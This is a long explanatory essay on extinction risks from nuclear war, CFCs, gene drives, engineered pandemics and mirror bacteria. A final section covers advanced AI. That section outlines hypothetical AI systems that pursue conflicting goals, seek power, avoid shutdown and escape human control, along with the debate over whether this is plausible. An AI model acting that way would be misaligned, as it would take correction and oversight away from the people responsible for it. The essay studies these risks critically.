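Willis and colleagues estimated the soot from a hypothetical attack with 50 bombs of 15 kilotons on each of the world's 31 cities of at least 10 million people. In the worst case, 165 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere. If only 6% of the soot gets that high, the rate they take from Reisner's study, the figure falls below 10 million tonnes.

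But even 10 million tonnes of soot would be a disaster. That amount falls between the first two rows of the table, in which 255 million and 926 million people go without food. Even if the sceptics are right about how high soot rises, a large attack on cities could still starve hundreds of millions of people. The dispute matters more for a small war, which might cause no famine if they are right. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) likewise concluded that these uncertainties could make the difference between a moderate nuclear winter and a barely perceptible one.

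The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), covers each step from explosion to famine. Its committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate deaths. It found that uncertainty builds up from step to step and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond.

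Researchers lack good data even on basic questions, such as how much there is to burn in modern cities, whose materials and safety rules differ from those of the cities that burned in the Second World War. They know little about how rubble burns or how well firefighters could work after a nuclear explosion, and they don't know how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. Most projections of how the oceans would respond come from a single model.

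The committee also thought many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too big. It judged that a country would more plausibly use about half its warheads than all of them. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 detonations, fewer than half the number in the last row of the table. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) described scientists as divided when the review came out.

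### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

If the worst row of the table is right, 360 million people die directly and 5.3 billion are left without food. That leaves about a billion of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modeled countries in 2010. Australia and New Zealand do best. Australians eat a lot of wheat, and in the simulations their wheat harvest either grows or shrinks only slightly. The two countries have more than 30 million people, while estimates of the fewest survivors who could restart a population range from about 150 to several thousand.

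This is why many researchers who consider nuclear winter a serious danger still don't expect it to cause extinction. Willis and colleagues quote Robock, one of the theory's best-known advocates, who thought that a severe nuclear winter would destroy civilisation but added that "we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way." The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* goes further and calls it careless to claim that nuclear war is an existential risk.

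Willis and colleagues also compare nuclear winter with the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The impact put 750 to 2,500 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, at least five times as much as the worst case in the table. A war could produce that much only if it hit every city of more than a million people and every one of them burned as badly as possible, which they consider implausible. They conclude that no plausible use of today's weapons, or even of the Cold War arsenals, would wipe out humanity.

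They report forecasts that fit this view. A group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.074%. Experts gave 8% and 0.55%. As a crude estimate, these figures suggest that the superforecasters expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, and the experts about one in 15. This fraction is the factor *e* in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. The experts' figure is too high to ignore for an event that would kill everyone.

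Scientists have been surprised before by how nuclear weapons could affect the atmosphere, which is one reason for caution. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out that nobody recognised nuclear winter until about four decades after the first bombs, and argues that we have no basis for assuming that most humans would survive a nuclear war. Scientists also realised only in the 1970s that nitrogen oxides from nuclear explosions could damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. They are still studying the consequences, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines them using simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot.

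The record is mixed, though. Physicists worried before the first test that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and in the 1950s many people feared that radiation would ruin human heredity. Willis and colleagues note that most of the worldwide dangers proposed since the late 1940s turned out to be impossible or improbable. To cause extinction, an undiscovered effect would also have to be unusual, since it would have to kill people on remote southern islands who had survived the known effects. The possibility of such an effect is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it does little to show that extinction is likely.

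Combined effects are harder to dismiss. Survivors might face cold, hunger, ultraviolet light and contaminated soil at the same time. Fallout might also kill birds and mammals but spare the insects they eat. The National Academies add that the oceans might stay cold for decades after the smoke clears. The models treat most of these problems separately or leave them out.

Much larger arsenals could cause human extinction. Feld estimated that fallout from more than a million megatons of fission would give people everywhere an average dose high enough to kill. In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a single bomb of 10,000 megatons, and Willis and colleagues calculate that a few hundred of these could form a "doomsday machine", a weapon built to kill everyone. The strategist Herman Kahn had argued that such a machine was physically possible. No country is known to have built one, and a government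 would have no obvious reason to.

Sixty thousand one-megaton bombs could cover all land with fallout, and Willis and colleagues think the Cold War weapons factories could have produced that many. Today's stockpiles are far below that number, but China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in 2026. A richer world could also afford far more bombs than the superpowers did. The reassuring conclusion applies only to the weapons that exist now, and it could stop being true if arsenals grow.

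### A refrigerant sold as safe

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), unlike nuclear weapons, were thought to be safe when they were introduced. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and other chemists working for General Motors found a replacement made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Midgley demonstrated its safety in 1930 by breathing in the gas and using it to blow out a candle. CFCs were much safer than the earlier gases for people near a refrigerator, and manufacturers went on to use them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

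CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them harmless indoors but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Rain doesn't wash them out either. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts for about a century, so *τ* in the first formula is around 100. Gas from leaking refrigerators and discarded spray cans mixes through the world's air, and some of it drifts up into the stratosphere.

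The stratosphere contains the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, O₃, and it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. At that height the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break CFC molecules apart and release chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

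ClO + O → Cl + O₂

These reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen, and leave the chlorine atom free to start again. It can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound, so a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can damage the whole ozone layer.

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The scientist James Lovelock had recently detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and Molina and Rowland asked what eventually happened to the gas. They calculated that it would reach the stratosphere and break down ozone there. CFCs had been on sale for more than 40 years by then, but nobody had yet measured any damage.

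Manufacturers disputed Molina and Rowland's theory, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted this, because the modellers had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that make chlorine much more destructive to ozone.

As Live Science's *Climate Success Story* recounts, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out ozone-destroying substances. The original treaty required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments ended nearly all production, by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in the rest. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The gases already in the air will take decades to disappear. In 2022, the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980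 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which production of ozone-destroying gases kept growing by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The seasonal hole over Antarctica became a year-round loss at both poles.

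In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays constant until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years, so measurements there would have given almost no warning. As ozone disappears, the air circulates differently and the tropical stratosphere cools, until it is cold enough for the same kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubles in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

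Newman's team didn't estimate deaths. More ultraviolet light would have caused many more skin cancers and cataracts and probably damaged crops and sea life, but it seems unlikely to have killed everyone. CFCs reached everybody, and the damage would have lasted for decades, but people could have covered their skin and grown some food under cover. They could also have stopped making CFCs at any time, as they did under the treaty.

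The world was also partly lucky that CFCs contained chlorine rather than bromine. Bromine destroys ozone in a similar way but is far more effective, atom for atom, and manufacturers chose chlorine without knowing any of this. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s. Scientists would probably not yet have known enough to understand it.

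The formula for deaths from aircraft, batteries and vaccines would not have predicted the harm from CFCs, because most of it would have fallen on people who had never owned a refrigerator. More testing would not have revealed the harm either, because the makers were testing for flammability and toxicity, and CFCs passed those tests easily.

A product is not necessarily safe just because nobody has called it an extinction threat. Nobody warned about CFCs for more than four decades, only because nobody had asked where the gas went. A lack of warnings is better evidence of safety if someone has checked what a product releases, how long the released substance lasts and what it reacts with. Rain soon washes out most of the smoke from a battery fire, and the proteins in a malaria vaccine break down in the body, so neither can build up in the air for a century.

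That check also has to be repeated when a product changes. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which contain no chlorine and barely affect the ozone layer. But hydrofluorocarbons turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too. RAND researchers also considered gases of this kind when they studied how an AI might try to kill everyone. Someone trying to cause such damage would not have the strong reasons to stop that a refrigerant company has when it learns of the harm.

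## Gene editing, engineered pathogens and mirror life: damage that copies itself

Factories had to make every kilogram of CFCs that reached the ozone layer, so governments could limit the damage by closing the production lines. But living things reproduce. If a harmful organism can thrive outside the laboratory, it hardly matters how little of it escaped, and closing the laboratory afterwards won't stop it from spreading.

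Most bioengineering poses no extinction threat. The field includes both a drug made for one baby and a hypothetical bacterium that might infect much of the animal kingdom. Their worst cases differ mainly because only the bacterium would be self-spreading, meaning that it could make more of itself and reach new people or places without further human effort.

### Edits that stay in one patient or one family

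KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a rare genetic disease that lets ammonia build up to poisonous levels in the blood. About half of babies with the severe form die in infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia took six months to make a gene-editing drug for his exact mutation. He got the first dose in February 2025 and went home that June.

The drug corrected a single letter of DNA in some of his liver cells. Nobody can catch that correction from him, and he is very unlikely to pass it on to children, because the drug acts on the liver. If the treatment had gone wrong, it would have harmed one child. A similar drug for a common disease might reach a million patients, but it could harm only those patients, just as a vaccine can harm only those who receive it.

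Heritable editing changes an embryo, so the edit ends up in all of the person's cells, including eggs or sperm. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

A heritable edit can outlive its first carrier, but it doesn't usually become more common. Each child of a carrier has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, so a carrier with two children passes it to one of them on average. A thousand edited babies would therefore lead to about a thousand carriers in each later generation. A harmful edit would tend to die out, because people who are ill have fewer children.

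### Gene drives and malaria vaccines

A gene drive is a genetic change that carriers pass on to more than the usual half of their offspring, so it spreads through a wild population. Animals have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. In a carrier, the drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching place on the other, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

Suppose that a share *p* of the relevant gene copies in a population carry the drive, that the animals mate at random and that the copying never fails. An animal lacks the drive only if it gets an ordinary copy from both parents, so the share of copies without the drive shrinks in each generation according to:

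1 − *p*′ = (1 − *p*)²

where *p*′ is the share in the next generation. If the drive starts at 1%, it spreads like this:

| Generation | Share with the drive | Share with an ordinary gene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 28% | 1% |
| 7 | 72% | 1% |
| 9 | 99% | 1% |

A mosquito generation takes about a month or less, so nine generations could pass within a year. Wild populations are patchy, and some mosquitoes develop mutations that block the gene drive, both of which can slow its spread. But in 2018, a team at Imperial College London reported that a drive had wiped out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations.

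Malaria researchers want to use gene drives either to reduce the number of mosquitoes or to make them unable to carry the parasite. Malaria vaccines serve the same purpose, but they have to be given to every child, in several doses, for as long as malaria exists. A successful gene drive would spread as mosquitoes breed, so it could protect people who have never seen a clinic. It also means that a health ministry that changed its mind could not simply stop, as it can with a vaccine, and that parents could not refuse it for their children.

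Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped invent the modern form of gene drive in 2013 and almost immediately began to warn about it. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that in 2016 Esvelt questioned whether scientists had the right to try something whose failure would affect the whole world. His group now works on drives that would spread locally and then stop.

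Even a gene drive that spread everywhere would alter only the target species and any close relatives that breed with it. It might remove a mosquito that other animals eat, or leave room for another species that carries a different disease. Malaria could also return after people had lost their partial immunity. These outcomes would be serious and hard to reverse, but none would come close to killing everyone.

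A gene drive would spread extremely slowly through humans. If the number of carriers doubled every generation, it would take 33 generations, or about 900 years, to go from one person to 8.2 billion. Any doctor who sequenced patients' DNA during that time could find it.

By the end of 2025 nobody had released a gene drive into the wild. The research group Target Malaria released modified mosquitoes without a drive in Burkina Faso in August 2025, and within two weeks the government ordered the project to stop. In December researchers in Tanzania reported that mosquitoes they had modified in a secure laboratory were much worse at carrying malaria parasites taken from local patients. They had designed the modification so that it couldn't spread by itself.

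The rules are mostly international guidance that each country applies in its own way. Members of the United Nations biodiversity convention agreed in 2018 that governments should assess each proposed release separately and seek the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities it might affect. The WHO recommends moving from the laboratory to small, contained trials and only then to open release. In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly voted down a call for a moratorium on genetically modifying wild species.

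National approval works poorly for gene drives because mosquitoes cross borders, so a drive approved in one country may spread to a neighbour that rejected it.

### Vaccines that spread

Some researchers want to vaccinate wild animals with harmless viruses that pass from one animal to the next. This could stop a disease in bats or rodents before it reached people, without the need to catch thousands of animals. Around 2000, Spanish scientists tried this with rabbits on a small island. They vaccinated about half of the rabbits they caught, and roughly half of the others later had antibodies.

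How far such a vaccine goes depends on its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of others that each infected animal or person infects. If *R* is below 1, each round of infection is smaller than the last and the chain dies out. The average number of animals that one vaccinated animal eventually accounts for, including itself, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

With *R* = 0.5 the total is two animals, and with *R* = 0.9 it is ten. A designer could aim for an *R* in this range to get some extra coverage without releasing something that spreads indefinitely. But viruses evolve, and a variant with *R* slightly above 1 would outlast the others and might reach places or species that nobody intended.

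The oral polio vaccine shows that this concern is realistic. It contains a weakened live virus that sometimes passes from vaccinated children to people around them, which usually helps protect them. But where vaccination rates are low, the virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. Outbreaks that began this way paralysed more than 1,000 people in 2020. The vaccine has prevented far more paralysis than it has caused, but once the virus is circulating, the number of people at risk no longer depends on the number of doses.

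### The arithmetic of an epidemic

When *R* is above 1, an outbreak grows. With *R* = 3, one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. If the tripling continued, the twentieth round would contain about 3.5 billion new cases, but growth would slow before then because more and more contacts would be with people who had already had the disease.

Epidemiologists estimate where this ends with the final-size equation. Let *z* be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. In a population of *N* people, *zN* people become infected and each exposes *R* others on average, which makes *RzN* exposures in total, or *Rz* per person. If exposures fall on people at random, the chance that a particular person gets none is exp(−*Rz*). Those people are the ones who escape, a share of 1 − *z*, so:

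*z* = 1 − exp(−*Rz*)

The equation has no simple solution, but trial and error works. For *R* = 3, putting *z* = 0.94 into the right-hand side gives 0.94 back, so about 94% of people catch the disease and 6% never do. In a world of 8.2 billion people, about 490 million would survive even if the disease killed everyone who caught it.

| *R* | Share infected | People who escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
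| 1.5 | 58% | 3.4 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 57 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 370,000 |
| 18 | 99.9999985% | 125 |

The last row is a reason not to take too much comfort from the third. Epidemiologists usually put *R* for the most contagious known human diseases at 12 to 18 when nobody is immune. If people mixed at random, a disease with an *R* of 18 would spare fewer than the roughly 150 people that White's simulated hunter-gatherers needed.

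However, the table's figures apply only if every infection kills. If a disease kills a share *f* of those who catch it, the survivors number *N*(1 − *zf*). With *R* = 3 and a death rate of 90%, about 1.3 billion people would survive. With *R* = 18 and a death rate of 99%, 82 million would survive, and nearly all of them would have caught the disease and recovered. A few infections kill almost everyone who falls ill and goes untreated, but none of them spreads easily between people.

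The model also assumes that anyone can meet anyone, so it leaves out isolated populations. A million people on islands that a disease never reaches will survive it whether *R* is 3 or 18. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed the islands to infected ships, and nobody there died of the influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of its population died.

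People also change their behaviour, such as by staying at home, which lowers *R*. Victims of a disease that kills quickly have less time to infect others, and doctors have more time to respond to one that kills slowly. Some people may also be immune because of their genes or an earlier infection.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It describes a single epidemic, but several different germs could spread at once or one after another. If each killed 94% of the people still alive, the first would leave 490 million, the second 29 million and the sixth fewer than 400. This assumes survivors keep meeting as many people as before. If they met only 6% as many, *R* would drop from 3 to 0.18 and the next outbreak would die out.

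The equation also includes only deaths from the disease itself, but a pandemic that killed most people would stop deliveries of food and medicine to many survivors. The equation omits germs that live in soil, water or animals and can return long after the last human case.

### Could an engineered pandemic kill everyone?

An engineered pathogen is a germ that someone has altered or designed, perhaps to make it more dangerous. Natural selection doesn't favour germs that kill all their hosts, because they would die out too, but a designer could ignore that limit, at least at first.

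The knowledge this would take is hard to separate from useful medicine. Doctors already use modified viruses to deliver gene therapies and attack some cancers, and to do this well they need to understand how viruses spread and avoid the immune system. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that such benefits and threats are linked, because people who can control a biological system well enough to improve it can often make it worse. He calls deadly engineered pandemics "speculative-but-plausible", and left a discussion of particular germs out of the published version of his talk because he saw no good reason to collect the details in public.

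*Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says biotechnology may be approaching the point where someone could use it to kill more than half of humanity, and that extinction is possible. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over the next century, counting some outcomes other than extinction. He reasoned partly that as the technology gets cheaper, it will eventually reach one of the very few people who would want to cause such a catastrophe.

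In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* (2023), part of a long series of posts against high estimates of extinction risk, the philosopher Thorstad argues that Ord exaggerates the risk from pathogens. A sceptic can accept that engineered germs might kill millions and still doubt that they could cause human extinction. The germ would have to spread very easily, kill practically everyone it infected, and reach isolated islands and people in hiding before anyone could close off access to them. RAND researchers likewise doubted in 2025 that a pathogen could cause extinction without further action against the survivors.

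Australia in effect tried something similar on rabbits in 1950, when scientists released a virus that killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. They would have welcomed eradication. The rabbit population crashed, but within a few years milder strains had taken over, because rabbits that lived longer spread the virus to more of the others. The survivors' descendants were also more resistant, and Australia still has many rabbits.

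A fungus that people accidentally carried around the world has driven about 90 species of amphibians to extinction, according to a 2019 estimate. It can survive in water, and some species carry it without getting very ill, so it doesn't die out when a vulnerable species becomes rare. Unlike humans, most of the lost species had small ranges. But the fungus shows that a disease can cause extinction, and that it is more likely to do so if it can survive without the species it kills.

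Forecasters disagree widely about how likely engineered pathogens are to cause human extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* analyses a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the typical superforecaster put the chance at 0.01% and the typical expert on biological risks put it at 1%, a hundred times higher. Yet the experts expected fewer biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, so they presumably thought a very bad attack was more likely to kill everyone.

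Neither the superforecasters nor the experts have a track record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters have done well on ordinary questions but may not know the biology, and people who already think engineered pandemics are dangerous are more likely to become experts on them. For a single outbreak of a germ that needs human hosts, the evidence from isolation and from rabbits favours the lower estimate. That evidence is less reassuring about a series of deliberate releases, and less still about an organism that could live without human hosts.

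### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life is hypothetical life that would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed DNA components.

Someone would have to build mirror life. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and this change would require reversing every molecule at once. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against building it unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. The 38 scientists who signed the article included two Nobel laureates.

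In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars for work towards synthetic mirror cells. Kate Adamala, who shared that grant, and the biochemist Michael Kay were among the scientists who had hoped to help create mirror life and then changed their minds, according to Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

Ornes reports that at a workshop in Virginia in 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the foundation to fund. They hoped to learn how cells work and to produce long-lasting drugs. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, recalls that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease.

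Esvelt was meanwhile studying the dangers of mirror life with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists the same question, and none could reassure him. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove that mirror cells would be an existential threat. They failed, and published a 299-page technical report with the article.

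The immune system recognises germs largely by their shape. Timothy Hand, an immunologist and co-author, was not worried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier step of detecting an invader. The cells that do this use chiral receptors, so they might miss a mirror bacterium entirely. Adamala and colleagues add that cells struggle to cut mirror proteins into the fragments they need to start a full immune response, and that these proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies in experiments.

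Ordinary bacteria constantly get into the body through small wounds and the lining of the gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in the blood and organs. They wouldn't need special adaptation to humans, so they might also infect a wide range of animals. Plants seem to have similar weaknesses, although scientists know less about these weaknesses.

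Mirror bacteria might also do well outdoors. Viruses and other microbes kill vast numbers of ordinary bacteria, but the viruses could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Most nutrients from living things would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness, and many common bacteria can live on those alone. Adamala and colleagues think many natural environments and potential hosts contain enough of these nutrients for mirror bacteria to grow.

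This removes much of the protection that limits an ordinary pandemic. The final-size equation counts infections from other people, and an outbreak ends when it runs out of them. Bacteria living in soil and water would go on exposing people however few were left. As an illustration, suppose that each person had a 10% chance per year of dying from such an infection, with no births and no improvement in protection. After *t* years the number of survivors would be roughly:

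*N* × exp(−0.1*t*)

That would leave 55 million people after 50 years and about 2,500 after 150. If the risk were much lower, births would make up for the deaths, since human populations have sometimes grown by 3% a year or more. Nobody knows what the risk would actually be, or whether it would be the same everywhere. People could also filter their air and water and grow food in sealed buildings, but this would be hard to keep up for generations if crops and wild plants were dying outside.

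Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not say that they expected this or that it would kill every human, so their warning is not a prediction of human extinction. Esvelt takes a stronger view and told Ornes that nobody has seriously tried to refute the idea that mirror life could wipe out everything.

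### What the sceptics say

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the claim about immunity. He points out in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and he thinks chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant natural germs to be more dangerous than mirror ones.

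Other scientists note that sugars called glycans already exist in both mirror-image forms, including in germs, and that the immune system can recognise either. This weakens the claim that mirror bacteria would be invisible to the immune system. But the body might still fail to fight them off, because recognising one molecule on a bacterium is only part of stopping an infection.

Antibiotics might help patients infected with mirror bacteria, but they would do little to protect the rest of nature. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that a few existing antibiotics might work and that scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines. It adds that the bacteria might become resistant and that protecting every affected species would likely be impossible.

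Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382 on my list" of dangers to humanity. He doubts that anyone will make it soon and isn't sure it would be dangerous, but he wants more research. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) collected a similar range of opinions. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be stable or competitive outside a laboratory. Another respondent took the danger "not at all" seriously because no one has come close to making mirror life.

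A mirror bacterium would need a complete set of working mirror parts, and scientists have yet to build even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues said in 2024 that mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*. Faster progress in biology, including from AI, would bring the date forward.

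Biologists can settle some of the argument safely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is funding experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. These molecules can't reproduce, so the experiments don't carry the risk that a living mirror bacterium would. It is harder to find out how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in a body or a river, because the decisive test would require making one.

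The argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous depends on plausible steps, several of which have some laboratory support, but there are reasons to doubt particular steps. The arguments so far don't provide a usable probability of harm. However, the benefits of mirror bacteria also look small, since chemists can make mirror drugs without them, so the probability of harm needn't be high to justify not creating the bacteria.

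### Keeping mirror life hypothetical

CFCs had been in use for decades before anyone warned about them, but the warning about mirror life came before anyone had created it, and scientists have mostly listened. According to Think Global Health, all known research aimed at making mirror bacteria has stopped. In February 2025 researchers met at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had discussed the risks of their field in 1975. Nearly 100 scientists, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

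UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large American funder of science, said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing. They consider mirror molecules a low risk but self-replicating mirror life an extraordinarily high one, according to the United Nations University.

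Governments have mostly held discussions so far. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, recommends clearly distinguishing mirror molecules from anything that can replicate itself. The US National Academies held a workshop and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In July 2026, a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that outlaws germ weapons, was one of several ideas being considered. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes talks among the treaty's members in August, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

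*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), argues against waiting for a first accident, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It recommends that the United States promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and that it work openly with China. Secret research, even for defence, could persuade other governments that they were in a race.

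Built-in safeguards would not remove the danger. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to do without the nutrient. Adamala and colleagues also think someone else could fairly easily remove the safeguard. Better detection might help a little. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, but finding it in the wild would not provide a way to get rid of it.

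Scientists still disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. Much of the argument is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Adamala would draw the line there because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might make useful drugs more efficiently, and he sees a very large gap between a ribosome and a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, who also co-wrote the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be well short of a mirror bacterium, so that going slightly past it would not put the world at risk.

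## Advanced AI: damage that could be planned

A mirror bacterium would need no aims to be dangerous, because it would feed and divide wherever it could. An AI model has no such destructive effect of its own. It is a very large file of numbers, and running it produces text, pictures and heat. If every data centre in the world caught fire at once, the fires themselves would probably kill fewer people than road accidents do in a week.

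People worry about AI because it might use other technologies to cause harm. A system that plans could choose between germs, chemicals and computer attacks, switch methods when one failed, and work around the people trying to stop it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two main fears, that people will use powerful AI as a weapon and that they will lose control of it. The plan is still people's own when they use AI as a weapon, whereas loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them.

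A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. A command might search the web, run a program or place an order. If a step fails, the error message becomes part of the model's next input, so the agent can try something else, which a bomb with a faulty fuse cannot do.

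### The argument for losing control

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, lists an irreversible loss of human control among the dangers of AI systems that pursue goals on their own. The usual argument for this danger has four premises:

- People build AI that is far better than they are at planning, science and persuasion.
- The AI has goals that conflict with what people want.
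- Those goals give it a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.
- People fail to notice or correct the problem in time.

A "goal" here means an outcome that a system's actions reliably push towards. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

The chance that all four premises are true is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. That product is about 6% if each premise has a 50% chance and about 66% if each has a 90% chance. People who disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates for all four together. Even if all four are true, the result is loss of control, and extinction would take further steps.

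Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, so it makes sense to check the premises one at a time.

### Superhuman ability

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. No known law of nature limits intelligence to the human level, and computers surpassed the best human chess players decades ago. AI can also work faster than people can, and many copies can run at once.

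Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people have always gained power by using tools. They therefore compare AI with people who have AI to help them. They expect AI to far outperform humans in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, such as predicting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, they think chance limits how well anyone can do and trained people are already close to that limit.

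The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there is no reason for the limit to be at human level. Political forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, and at each stage the best existing method could have looked like the limit. This is a good answer to the claim of a human-level limit, but it doesn't establish how far above human level the limit is. Some knowledge also comes only from experiments, such as drug trials, which take months or years however clever their designers are.

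Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology, objects that people who warn about superintelligence seldom explain how anyone would build it. He compares them to someone who lectures biologists on how to fence in cloned dinosaurs without first showing that dinosaurs can be cloned. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, he asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI would get much better.

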